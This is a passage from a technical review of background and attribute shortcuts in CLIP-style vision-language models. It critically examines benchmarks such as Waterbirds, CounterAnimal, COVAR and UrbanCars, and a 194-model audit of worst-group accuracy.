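If CLIP strongly favours land, the comparison between "waterbird on land" and "landbird on land" gets most of the weight. A temperature $\tau$ above 1 makes the context estimate less confident. With $\tau=1$, the procedure reduces to summing $e^{s(y,z)}$ over all contexts for each class, which resembles an ordinary prompt ensemble.

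The table shows worst-group accuracy. The longer list of backgrounds adds nine more to land and water, including forest, beach and sky.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, no context | 16.1% | 47.3% | 26.8% | 44.6% |
| Land or water | 16.1% | 66.1% | 16.1% | 44.9% |
| Eleven backgrounds | 35.7% | 60.3% | 41.1% | 61.1% |
| CelebA, no context | 73.9% | 75.8% | 62.0% | 77.4% |
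| Gender | 80.4% | 76.7% | 65.1% | 74.3% |
| Gender, age and race | 82.5% | 75.9% | 69.2% | 80.8% |

The longer list of backgrounds helps all four models, but naming only land or water clearly helps just one and makes ViT-B/16 worse. On CelebA, the gains are smaller, and naming gender alone lowers ViT-L/14's score.

An and colleagues ran both benchmarks on the training images, so their scores are not comparable with the usual test results. If the worst group on Waterbirds is the 56 waterbirds on land, as the exact percentages imply, ResNet-50 improved from 9 correct answers to 20. An and colleagues also chose the temperature that worked best on each dataset, which requires labels.

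For ViT-L/14, naming the background in the prompt changes which group is worst. Without context, worst-group accuracy is 44.64%, or 25 of the 56 waterbirds on land. With land or water in the prompt, it is 44.94%, which fits 475 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water and no other group. The average accuracy of 90.55% without context means that the model had classified at least 60% of the waterbirds on water correctly. Naming the background therefore lowered accuracy on this group by at least 15 points, even though worst-group accuracy barely changed. The longer list did better, with at least 35 of the waterbirds on land and 61% of those on water classified correctly.

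An and colleagues compared contexts with random strings of the same length. On ImageNet and four variants of it, the random strings produced between about 30% and 55% of the gain from real contexts. On EuroSAT, random strings lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while real contexts raised it by 4.3. So the contexts do more than add words to average over, at least for average accuracy. They did not repeat this comparison on Waterbirds or CelebA.

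### Changing the feature in the image

A high score for "tiger, which has stripes" shows only that the image and the phrase have similar embeddings. Testing whether the stripes affect the score requires changing them in the image and checking whether the score changes.

An and colleagues similarly tested whether a description of context has to be correct to improve accuracy. They altered ImageNet pictures in 13 ways, such as turning them upside down, blurring them or inverting their colours, and then added a correct, incorrect or random description of the alteration to the prompts. The correct description raised accuracy by 1.16 points on average, the incorrect one by 0.57 and random characters by 0.64. About half the gain from the correct description came from adding any text, and the rest depended on the description being true.

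Heatmaps provided an estimate of which parts of a Waterbirds image affect the score. Naming the correct background raised the bird's share of the heatmap from 62.8% to 66.3%, while incorrect and random text left it almost unchanged. But heatmaps are calculated from the score's gradients, so they show where small changes to the pixels would affect the score. They cannot establish what would happen if the background were different.

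Tian and colleagues' subset comes closer, but they selected images without the spurious attribute instead of removing it from images. An aircraft photographed without sky may also be partly hidden or seen from an unusual angle, and either could lower accuracy.

For a description, a better test would compare a picture $x$ with a copy $x'$ in which someone has painted out the stripes and changed nothing else. Let $d$ be "tiger, which has stripes" and $r$ the same phrase with random characters in place of "stripes". Writing $s(x,d)$ for the similarity of image and phrase, the quantity to measure is

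$$\Delta=\bigl[s(x,d)-s(x',d)\bigr]-\bigl[s(x,r)-s(x',r)\bigr]$$

Both scores may fall because the edited animal looks less like a tiger. If they fall equally, $\Delta$ is zero and the word "stripes" has no specific link to the stripes in the picture. A positive $\Delta$ over many pictures would show that there is such a link.

With class descriptions written by a language model, CLIP could still rely on the jungle behind a tiger. Showing that the descriptions make it use the intended features requires pictures of the same animal on different backgrounds, like the birds that Kirichenko and colleagues placed on plain grey. The predicted class should change less often with the background when the descriptions are used, and this reduction should be larger than the one from random text of the same length.

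## CounterAnimal: a test built from CLIP's own background errors

CounterAnimal is a set of 13,100 photographs for comparing CLIP's accuracy on the same kinds of animal against different backgrounds. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) selected the photographs using the mistakes of one CLIP model. Every CLIP model they tested was 9 to 30 points less accurate on the hard half of the set. Later studies found that much of this drop has causes other than the background.

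### Why older tests might miss CLIP's shortcuts

Researchers had mostly tested CLIP's robustness on variants of ImageNet designed to expose the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models. CLIP learned from web data, which has its own correlations, so it may rely on shortcuts that these variants don't test. Its training data may also include the test images or similar ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that high scores on these variants are weak evidence that CLIP avoids shortcuts learned from the web, and that a test for such shortcuts should start from CLIP's own errors.

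The claim about how the variants were built is only partly true. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an ImageNet-trained network got wrong, but ImageNetV2 is just a newer set of test images. The argument still works with the weaker premise that nobody designed these variants to test for correlations in web data.

### How the photographs were chosen

Wang and colleagues built the set in four steps:

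1. They took animal names from ImageNet's list of classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of wildlife.
2. They removed by hand any photographs that had the wrong label, were damaged, showed several kinds of animal, or showed an animal that was small or mostly hidden.
3. They labelled each background by hand, using 14 categories such as water, snow, grass, sky and human (for example, an insect on someone's hand).
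4. They classified every photograph with a ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-text pairs. The model had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names.

CounterAnimal includes animals for which CLIP's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the easy set contains photographs with the background where accuracy was highest, and the hard set contains those with the background where it was lowest. The dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

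For ice bears (ImageNet's name for polar bears), accuracy falls from 97.62% on snow to 70.91% on grass. For vultures it falls from 87.76% in the sky to 41.84% in trees, and for dung beetles from 56.92% on earth to 17.02% on a hand.

### CLIP models and ImageNet models

The table shows accuracy averaged over the 45 animals, so each animal counts equally. DataComp is a web dataset filtered for quality.

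| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% | 17.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
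| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues report that ImageNet models lose less accuracy than CLIP models on CounterAnimal, the reverse of the usual result on ImageNet variants. OpenAI's CLIP models lose 6.5 points more than ImageNet models with the same architecture for ViT-B/16, and 8 points more for ViT-B/32. But the ImageNet models also start from higher accuracy, because they were trained on labelled pictures of these same classes.

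The difference is less consistent between CLIP and ImageNet models with similar easy accuracy. At about 85% easy accuracy, the ImageNet model is 4.7 points better on the hard set. At about 89% it is 1.6 points better, and at about 73% the CLIP model is slightly ahead. Wang and colleagues also fitted a trend line to each family of models and say that this supports their conclusion.

MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, two chatbots that accept images and use CLIP-style image encoders, had to choose among 20 names instead of 1,000. Their accuracy fell by 8.3 and 10.0 points from the easy to the hard photographs, but they got fewer than half of even the easy ones right. The comparison with CLIP on this easier task is unreliable, because the CounterAnimal paper lists the same CLIP scores for 20 names as for 1,000, to two decimal places.

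### Does contrastive training protect against shortcuts?

Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that CLIP's training objective gives no special protection against spurious correlations. In their model, each image and its caption depend on two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background. Let $y=\pm1$ be the class and $a=\pm1$ the background, which matches the class with probability $p$. The animal feature has mean $y$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the background feature has mean $\mu a$ and variance $\sigma_s^2$. Both encoders are linear, and the loss is a simplified version of CLIP's.

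If $p$ is close to 1 and $\mu$ is at least $(\sigma^2+2)/2$, their theorem puts the error rate on images with the wrong background at no less than about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2\mu p-\sigma^2-2}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_s^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, take $\sigma^2=1$, $\sigma_s^2=0.25$, $\mu=2$ and $p$ almost 1. The classifier then gets at least 66% of images with the wrong background wrong, while a companion bound puts its accuracy on images with the usual background at 98% or more.

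The theorem shows that contrastive training can learn a strong background shortcut, but not that contrastive training is worse than ordinary supervised training. It therefore cannot explain why CLIP would lose more accuracy than ImageNet models. The theorem also assumes that captions reflect the background as well as the animal.

To test the theory, Wang and colleagues made ColoredCOCO, a dataset of objects from nine classes in which 80% of each class's training images have the same background colour. They fine-tuned CLIP on it using either the contrastive loss or ordinary supervised training. The contrastive version was not meaningfully more robust, even when the captions named the background colour. This experiment tests a shortcut learned during fine-tuning, whereas CounterAnimal is meant to reveal shortcuts CLIP already learned in pretraining.

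### Selecting by one model's errors

Choosing photographs by one model's mistakes exaggerates that model's weakness. The model used for selection has the largest drop, 30.2 points, while three other ViT-B/32 models trained on different data drop 22 to 24 points. The 5% threshold is also low compared with the sampling error. An average animal has about 159 easy and 132 hard photographs, so near 50% accuracy the standard error of the difference in accuracy between the two groups is about six points. Some animals could have passed the threshold by chance, especially since the rule compares the best of several backgrounds with the worst.

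Selecting images by one model's errors also favours models that make different mistakes. Suppose two models are equally accurate and equally reliant on backgrounds, but for different animals. A test made from the first model's errors will make the second look more robust. ImageNet models may benefit in this way, since they probably share fewer errors with the CLIP model used for selection than other CLIP models do. A fair check would be to build a second test set from an ImageNet model's errors and see whether CLIP models then lose less accuracy.

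Wang and colleagues deliberately biased the set towards CLIP's errors, and they defend this by showing that the drop also appears in other CLIP models. With the same training data, ViT-B/16 loses 20.9 points and ViT-L/14 loses 17.6. With the same architecture, the model trained by OpenAI loses 23.5 and the one trained on the larger LAION-2B loses 24.2. These drops are much too large to be a quirk of one model, but they would also appear if the hard photographs were simply harder to recognise. ImageNet models also show drops, which suggests that this is part of the explanation.

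### What else differs between the easy and hard photographs

The background of a wildlife photograph is related to what the animal is doing. Flamingos, pelicans and black storks have sky as their hard background, so those photographs mostly show flying birds. For Arctic foxes and ptarmigans, the easy background is snow and the hard one is grass. Both animals are white in winter and largely brown in summer, so their colour changes with the background.

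One way to separate these causes is to remove the background. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each photograph. They placed one object on plain grey, then cropped the picture around it and enlarged it. For ViT-L/14, the gap between the easy and hard sets fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. For DataComp's ViT-L/14 and a ViT-H/14 trained on another filtered dataset, the gap stayed at about 10 and 6 points respectively.

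Rubinstein and colleagues chose the object that CLIP matched best to the true class, which requires knowing the label. This matters little here, since choosing without the label left a gap of 8.8 points. The background therefore seems to account for at most 6.5 points of ViT-L/14's 15-point gap. Its share could be smaller, because cropping also removes differences in how large the animals appear.

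### Heatmaps and their blind spot

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, instead tried to find the cause of each error. Their method sorts the patches of an image into seven clusters, hides one cluster at a time from the image encoder, and builds a heatmap from how much the similarity to the predicted class falls each time. They classify an error as background-driven or foreground-driven based on how the heatmap overlaps with an automatically drawn outline of the foreground.

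They found that ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, and attributed 6.23% and 7.26% to the background. The last two figures must be shares of the errors, not of all photographs, because in the same chart, confusion between similar-looking classes accounts for 60.4%, which is more than either error rate. As a share of all photographs, background-driven errors rise from 2.0% to 3.4%, which accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point increase in the error rate.

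This is probably an underestimate, because the heatmap shows what makes an image resemble the predicted class, not why that class beat the correct one. Suppose that in a photograph of a jaguar on grass, the cat adds 0.20 to the scores for both "jaguar" and "cheetah", while the grass adds 0.01 to "jaguar" and 0.03 to "cheetah". The grass causes the error, but the method would call it foreground-driven because most of the cheetah score comes from the cat. The outlines also include any other prominent objects, so an error caused by an object that often appears beside the animal can count as foreground-driven too.

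Waterbirds can be used to check the heatmaps, because mismatched backgrounds are a known cause of errors on it. A supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* reports that the heatmaps put an average of only 16% of their weight on the background in misclassified Waterbirds images. Another method put 4% there. The estimated role of the background therefore depends heavily on the method.

### COVAR: keeping the animal and changing the scene

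Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, which changes the picture itself. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 new scenes, such as a desert or a living room, producing 33,000 pictures. They then made 11 altered copies of each picture by flipping it or changing its scale, viewpoint, position, rotation or crop, which brought the total to 396,000.

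With ViT-B/16, changing only the background lowered accuracy by an average of 23.78 points. Accuracy barely dropped for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes but fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

The drop also shows that the heatmap method undercounts errors caused by the background. ViT-B/16 misclassified 47.8% of the pictures with new backgrounds. If the edits changed nothing else, the new backgrounds caused about half of those errors, but the heatmap method attributed only 15.6% to the background. Image editing can also lower accuracy by damaging the object or leaving unnatural traces. However, 41 people rated how well the edits preserved the object, and the average was 4.86 out of 5.

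Other changes also matter. The table shows OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on some of the altered copies.

| Change, in addition to the new background | Accuracy | Errors attributed to background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 15.6% |
| Horizontal flip | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| Rotation | 42.6% | 16.0% |
| Vertical flip | 35.2% | 14.2% |
| New viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| Smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% |

COVAR does not fully separate scale from background. Agarwal and colleagues made objects smaller by extending the scene around them, which also added background. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant on a railway track, but called it a freight car once it was smaller. Every altered copy also has a new background, so COVAR cannot be used to measure the effect of changing scale or viewpoint in an object's usual surroundings.

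### Searching for shortcuts nobody listed

CounterAnimal and COVAR both test backgrounds because backgrounds were expected to matter. Three other projects look for shortcuts without choosing the attribute in advance.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from 11,225 mistakes that GPT-4o made on questions about images. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of them to a spurious feature, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day, and human reviewers agreed with 194 of these attributions. For each of the 194, the researchers generated ten images with the feature and ten without, and kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature present. Wang and colleagues did not check in this way whether the background caused the errors. The SpuriVerse check is noisy, however. With ten images on each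 side, a 30-point difference can be only about 1.3 standard errors, so some cases could have passed by luck.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked inside CLIP. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each image embedding as a combination of a few components from a large collection, here 64 out of 30,000. Many of the components correspond to something recognisable. To estimate how much component $j$ contributes to a similarity score $s$, they multiply its activation $a_j$ by the rate at which the score changes with it:

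$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j}$$

They compare this contribution with its usual value for images of the class. If an image from outside the class scores highly and a component contributes more than three standard deviations above its usual value, they inspect that component by hand. This way they found more than 220 failures of four kinds: words with two meanings (such as "crane"), compound names (such as "Egyptian cat"), writing in the image, and spurious visual features.

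Text prompts were more robust than linear classifiers to the spurious visual features, but did worse with writing and ambiguous words. Their greater robustness may partly reflect how Dreyer and colleagues chose the test cases. Fifty of the spurious features came from an earlier search for shortcuts in ImageNet, and a classifier trained on ImageNet is especially likely to have learned those shortcuts.

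They also examined a linear melanoma classifier trained on the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images. One component responded to a red tint, so they changed the amount of red in the images. This lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. These changes in accuracy confirmed that the classifier used the tint, which the component's contribution alone could not prove.

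*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) searches for associations in image retrieval. One model writes a caption for every image in a collection, and a language model lists the things each caption mentions. SPELUNKA then compares how often each thing appears in the captions of a query's top results with how often it appears in the whole collection's captions. If smiles appear in 30% of captions overall but 42% of those for the top results, smiling is over-represented by 12 percentage points. This is close to what MaxSkew measures, but nobody has to choose the groups beforehand.

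A captioning model can be biased as well. If it mentions an item in a fraction $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a fraction $\beta$ of those that don't, the measured shift is on average

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

The direction is therefore correct as long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. This assumes that error rates are the same in the top results as in the rest of the collection. If the captioning model shares CLIP's shortcuts, for instance by mentioning water in every caption of a duck image, that assumption fails and SPELUNKA could report a false association.

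For the query "person" on FairFace, Apple's AIMv2 over-represented Asian women by 18.7 points and Asian men by 16.9, compared with 5.7 and 6.9 for CLIP ViT-B/16. When Parent and colleagues repeated the test on a second set of faces, 14 of the 15 associations they could compare had the same direction, although some were tiny.

Their Waterbirds test is less convincing. SPELUNKA extracted words such as "water", "ocean" and "forest", which they take as evidence that it recovered the known shortcut. But half of the test images show water and half show land, so these words should be common in the captions whether or not CLIP relies on the background.

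### What this means for Waterbirds

Waterbirds was not built from the errors of ImageNet models, so the argument for CounterAnimal applies to it only indirectly. Its training set is deliberately imbalanced so that models trained on it learn a shortcut, and Yang, Lee and colleagues call such benchmarks contrived for pretrained models. Its test images can still reveal a shortcut that a model learned in pretraining.

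Waterbirds is a cleaner test than CounterAnimal in one respect: its birds are pasted in, so their pose and plumage do not change with the background. When Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the background with grey, ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 83.6% to 96.0%, which removed about three quarters of the errors. On CounterAnimal, a grey background left more than half of the same model's gap.

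The starting score of 83.6% is far above the baselines that other papers report for zero-shot ViT-L/14. Rubinstein and colleagues had CLIP choose among the names of individual bird species, instead of the class names "waterbird" and "landbird", and then checked whether the chosen species was a waterbird or a landbird. For ResNet-50, this gave 72.9%, also well above the published baselines.

More specific class names therefore seem to fix much of the failure on Waterbirds, without training or removing the background. With these names, ViT-L/14 performs about as well as PRISM and the contrastive adapter. Methods that edit the prompts or embeddings may be correcting a problem that the usual class names helped to create. CounterAnimal already uses ordinary names such as "flamingo", so renaming its classes would not give the same easy improvement.

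Waterbirds also tests only one pair of backgrounds, land and water. A method that removes the difference between them may not help a model classify a polar bear on grass or a beetle on a hand.

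## An audit of 194 models: scale, training data and worst-group accuracy

Most methods for correcting CLIP have been tested mainly on the models OpenAI released in 2021. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public models without correction to see which design choices are associated with higher worst-group accuracy. On UrbanCars, a benchmark with two spurious attributes, larger models did no better, while the amount and quality of training data seemed to matter. Wang and colleagues had found nearly the reverse on CounterAnimal, where larger models lost less accuracy on the hard photographs and more data alone did not help. Much of this conflict disappears when the comparison includes only models that both studies tested.

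### UrbanCars and its eight groups

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) made each UrbanCars image by pasting a car onto a background and adding an object to the car's right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as pickups and vans. The background may be an alley or a forest road, and the object may be a traffic light or a cow. The car, background and object each have two types, which gives eight groups.

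In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both fail to match in only 0.25% of each class's images, or about 10 in 4,000. The test set has the same number of images in every group.

Li and colleagues wanted to show that fixing one shortcut can strengthen another. When they trained a network with Group DRO using labels for the background only, the accuracy lost to an unusual background fell from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the accuracy lost to an unusual object rose from 11.3 points to 26.9.

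UrbanCars tests a zero-shot classifier only for shortcuts inherited from pretraining. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports a test set of 1,000 images, or 125 per group, which gives a standard error of about 4.5 points for group accuracies near 50%.

### What goes with higher accuracy

The 194 models belong to 16 families and were trained on 24 datasets. They have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and their datasets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 if the models are in the same order on both quantities and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

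| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | | 0.68 | 0.27 |

ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

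The correlation of 0.05 between parameter count and UrbanCars accuracy depends on the prompts. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with 80 templates, it rose to 0.19, which would be statistically significant if the 194 models were independent. The correlation for data size rose to 0.49. Model size still mattered less on UrbanCars than on the other two benchmarks, but Sarridis and colleagues overstate the result when they call it "irrelevant".

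They also suggest that larger models get better at exploiting context, which helps when the background and object match the car. Their breakdown only partly supports this. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 on images where both attributes matched and 0.16 where neither did, so larger models gained less on the second kind of image but did not get worse.

### Matched comparisons

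Larger models also tend to be newer and trained on more data, so a raw correlation doesn't isolate the effect of size. Sarridis and colleagues therefore found 11 sets of models that differ in size but share a family, training dataset, patch size and image resolution. Across the 26 pairs of smaller and larger models in these sets, the larger model scored on average 2.63 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.56 lower on CelebA and 4.22 lower on UrbanCars.

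Larger models can have a higher average score even if they do worse than small models trained on the same data. Suppose, as an invented example, that small models score 60% after training on a small dataset and 80% after training on a large one, while large models score 58% and 78%. Large models are then two points worse with either training set. But if eight in ten small models used the small dataset and eight in ten large models used the large one, the small models would average 64% and the large ones 74%.

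On CelebA, the loss of 0.56 points is about one photograph in a group of 180, so it is better read as no effect. The UrbanCars loss is larger but varies widely across the matched sets.

| Models | Sizes, smallest first | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | L, H, g, bigG | 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0%, 78.4% |
| SigLIP 2, 256-pixel images | B, L, giant | 82.4%, 34.4%, 50.4% |
| SigLIP 2, 384-pixel images | B, L, giant | 78.4%, 38.4%, 73.6% |
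| MetaCLIP 2, 224-pixel images | H, bigG | 46.1%, 52.0% |
| MetaCLIP 2, 378-pixel images | H, bigG | 76.8%, 31.2% |

SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are CLIP-style models whose training loss is computed separately for each image-text pair. They account for the whole average drop in score, since their nine model pairs lose 14.9 points on average while the other 17 gain about 1.5. Every step from a base-size (B) to a large (L) SigLIP model lowers the score by 10 to 48 points.

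The average also gives more weight to larger sets, because a set of four models supplies six pairs and a set of two supplies one. Comparing only the smallest and largest model in each set gives a loss of 10.8 points, with a standard error of about 5.5. This result is suggestive, but several sets repeat the same models at different resolutions, so the true uncertainty is greater.

In MetaCLIP 2, increasing the image resolution raises the H model's worst-group accuracy by 31 points but lowers the bigG model's by 21. Sampling error cannot explain changes this large, and it is hard to see why higher resolution would make one model much less reliant on backgrounds and the other much more so.

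Because there are only two possible answers, a small shift in the balance between the urban and country prompts could be enough, as it was with "non-blond hair" on CelebA. Accuracy for each of the eight groups would help settle this, but Sarridis and colleagues do not report it.

*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that zero-shot accuracy first rises and then falls as the text encoder grows, while linear-probe accuracy on the same models does not fall. If the larger models in the audit also have larger text encoders, some of their losses could come from the prompt embeddings rather than the image encoder.

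Image patch size had a steadier effect. Going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars in six of seven matched comparisons, and by 6.8 points on average.

### Prompts that leave out most country cars

The audit describes urban cars as "compact", "sports" and "sedan", and country cars as "truck", "jeep" and "pickup". But Li and colleagues' list of 68 country cars consists mostly of vans, minivans and SUVs other than Jeeps. It also includes an Aston Martin convertible, although the coupe version counts as urban. A model that can distinguish a minivan from a truck has no suitable label for the minivan, so it may classify the image by its background.

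This could penalise models that recognise body types more precisely. Adding "SUV" and "van" to the country prompts would be an easy way to test this. The 80-template rerun probably kept the same six car types and, if so, does not test it.

Results from other prompts confirm that UrbanCars scores are fragile. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) reports exactly 50% overall accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy for zero-shot CLIP. A linear probe on the same model's embeddings reached 81.2% overall, so the embeddings evidently contained information about the cars that the prompts did not use.

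*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) measures the effects of the background and object shortcuts separately for three CLIP models. Accuracy was 80% to 84% when both the background and object matched the car, 68% to 75% when only the object was unusual, and 33% to 36% when only the background was unusual. The background seems to account for most of the lost accuracy in all three models.

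### How much does curation help?

Sarridis and colleagues base their strongest claim about data quality on a comparison of two datasets of similar size. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, average 78.7% on UrbanCars. Those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the researchers call unfiltered, average 54.1%. They attribute the 25-point gap "to curation alone".

The architectures differ as well. DFNDR-2B comes from the same paper as MobileCLIP2, a family of efficient models that averages 80.1%, so the dataset's score may partly reflect the model family. Besides filtering the data, DFNDR-2B's makers added training signals produced by other models. DFN-2B, a related dataset without that addition, averages 62.8%, about the same as the loosely filtered LAION-2B at 62.2%.

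Model size widens the gap further. The two base-size CommonCrawl models score 69.2% and 70.8%, while the larger ones score between 26.8% and 55.6% and lower the average. The label "unfiltered" is also doubtful, because the public models trained on 2.5 billion CommonCrawl pairs appear to be from the MetaCLIP project, which selected its pairs to balance the subjects they cover.

Dataset averages can be misleading, as two datasets of 400 million pairs show. The curated MetaCLIP-400M averages 47.5%, well below LAION-400M at 60.3%. But with the same architecture, MetaCLIP-400M does better, scoring 71.2% against 66.4% for ViT-B/16 and 54.4% against 52.0% for ViT-B/32. Curation probably helps, but only by a few points in these pairs.

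CounterAnimal supports that milder conclusion. The accuracy of a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B was 16.0 points lower on hard photographs than on easy ones, compared with 10.2 points lower for one trained on DFN-2B.

### Why CounterAnimal gave different answers

The next table shows results on both benchmarks for models that appear in both studies. Some of the UrbanCars scores seem to average more than one version of a model. On CounterAnimal, a smaller drop is better.

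| Model | Training data | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy | CounterAnimal drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 51.2% | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 66.4% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 67.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 72.8% | 16.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 48.8% | 12.6 |
| ViT-g/14 | LAION-2B | 70.0% | 13.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 78.4% | 10.6 |

The choice of models explains much of the conflict over the effect of size. Wang and colleagues based their conclusion on OpenAI's models and models trained on LAION-2B, and did not test SigLIP. Among the LAION-2B models, the largest is also the best on UrbanCars, and in the audit's six matched pairs trained on this dataset, the larger model scores 6.3 points higher on average. Only ViT-H/14 clearly breaks the pattern, scoring 24 points lower than ViT-L/14 on UrbanCars but higher on CounterAnimal.

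The two studies also covered different ranges of dataset size. Training ViT-B/16 on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M changes its score by less than one point on either benchmark. The audit also includes models trained on much smaller datasets, which strengthen its correlation. Models trained on CommonPool, a web collection available in several sizes, average 21.2% on UrbanCars with 13 million pairs, 40.7% with 128 million and 62.0% with one billion, but 60.8% with 12.8 billion. These models also differ in architecture, but the pattern suggests that more data stops helping at around a billion pairs.

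Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, reached a similar conclusion from 84 models. They plotted accuracy on ImageNet photographs labelled for their backgrounds against overall accuracy. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs all followed the same trend. Models trained on OpenAI's data were more accurate on these photographs at the same overall accuracy.

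That last result agrees with CounterAnimal but not with UrbanCars. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 loses 3.5 points less than the LAION-2B version on CounterAnimal, but scores 16 points lower on UrbanCars. Both comparisons use the same two models, so the benchmarks must be measuring different things.

CounterAnimal and UrbanCars differ partly in the number of possible answers. On CounterAnimal, CLIP chooses among 1,000 names, and a model that recognises animals better has fewer plausible wrong answers on any background. The drop also tends to shrink as accuracy on the easy photographs approaches 100%, although Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions hold after allowing for this. UrbanCars has only two possible answers, includes a second shortcut and scores only the worst of eight groups, so an unsuitable prompt can lower the score far more. I expect CounterAnimal to be the better guide to ordinary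 recognition and UrbanCars to be the better guide to how badly a two-way prompt can fail.

### A newer model or a corrected old one?

On CelebA, a newer model with no correction often matches an older one with a training-free correction. Ye and colleagues used three such corrections to raise the worst-group accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 74.0% to between 82% and 84%. In the audit, SigLIP 2 with a ViT-B/16 encoder reached 87.2% uncorrected, and the best SigLIP model reached 89.2%. Project-Probe-Aggregate, which trains on labelled images, is slightly ahead at 90.4% on ViT-L/14.

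The audit used a longer list of hair colours than most papers, but better prompts alone do not explain the difference, since OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored only 72.2% with the same list. The best SigLIP model may also have little gender shortcut left to correct. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.2%, which does not correspond to any whole number of the 180 blond men, so its worst group must be a different one, and it must have classified at least 161 of the blond men correctly.

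The comparison on UrbanCars is less reliable. The best SigLIP model scored 86.4% without correction. In Mertia and colleagues' tests on CLIP, PRISM scored 1.6%, or 30.7% when given the true shortcuts. A linear classifier trained on PRISM's corrected embeddings scored 17.7% with the true shortcuts, below the 38.7% of a linear probe with no correction. Mertia and colleagues' own method, which learns to separate similar-looking images of different classes, scored 81.2%. Their tests used different prompts and apparently a smaller test set than the SigLIP evaluation, so the five-point difference between their method and SigLIP means little.

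Training on the task can still do better than changing the encoder. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports 94.1% for a ResNet-50 corrected with a hand-written list of shortcuts, up from 20.0% with ordinary training.

Sarridis and colleagues did not test Waterbirds, where corrections have produced their largest gains. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, compared uncorrected models on it, but mainly studied which images a model leaves unanswered when its two class scores are close. With a threshold meant to let each model answer 80% of images, the answer rate for the least-answered group fell below the overall rate by 13.3 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, 15.6 for a SigLIP ViT-B/16 and 22.0 for a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B. The newer models did no better by this measure, though it does not show how accurately they classify each group.

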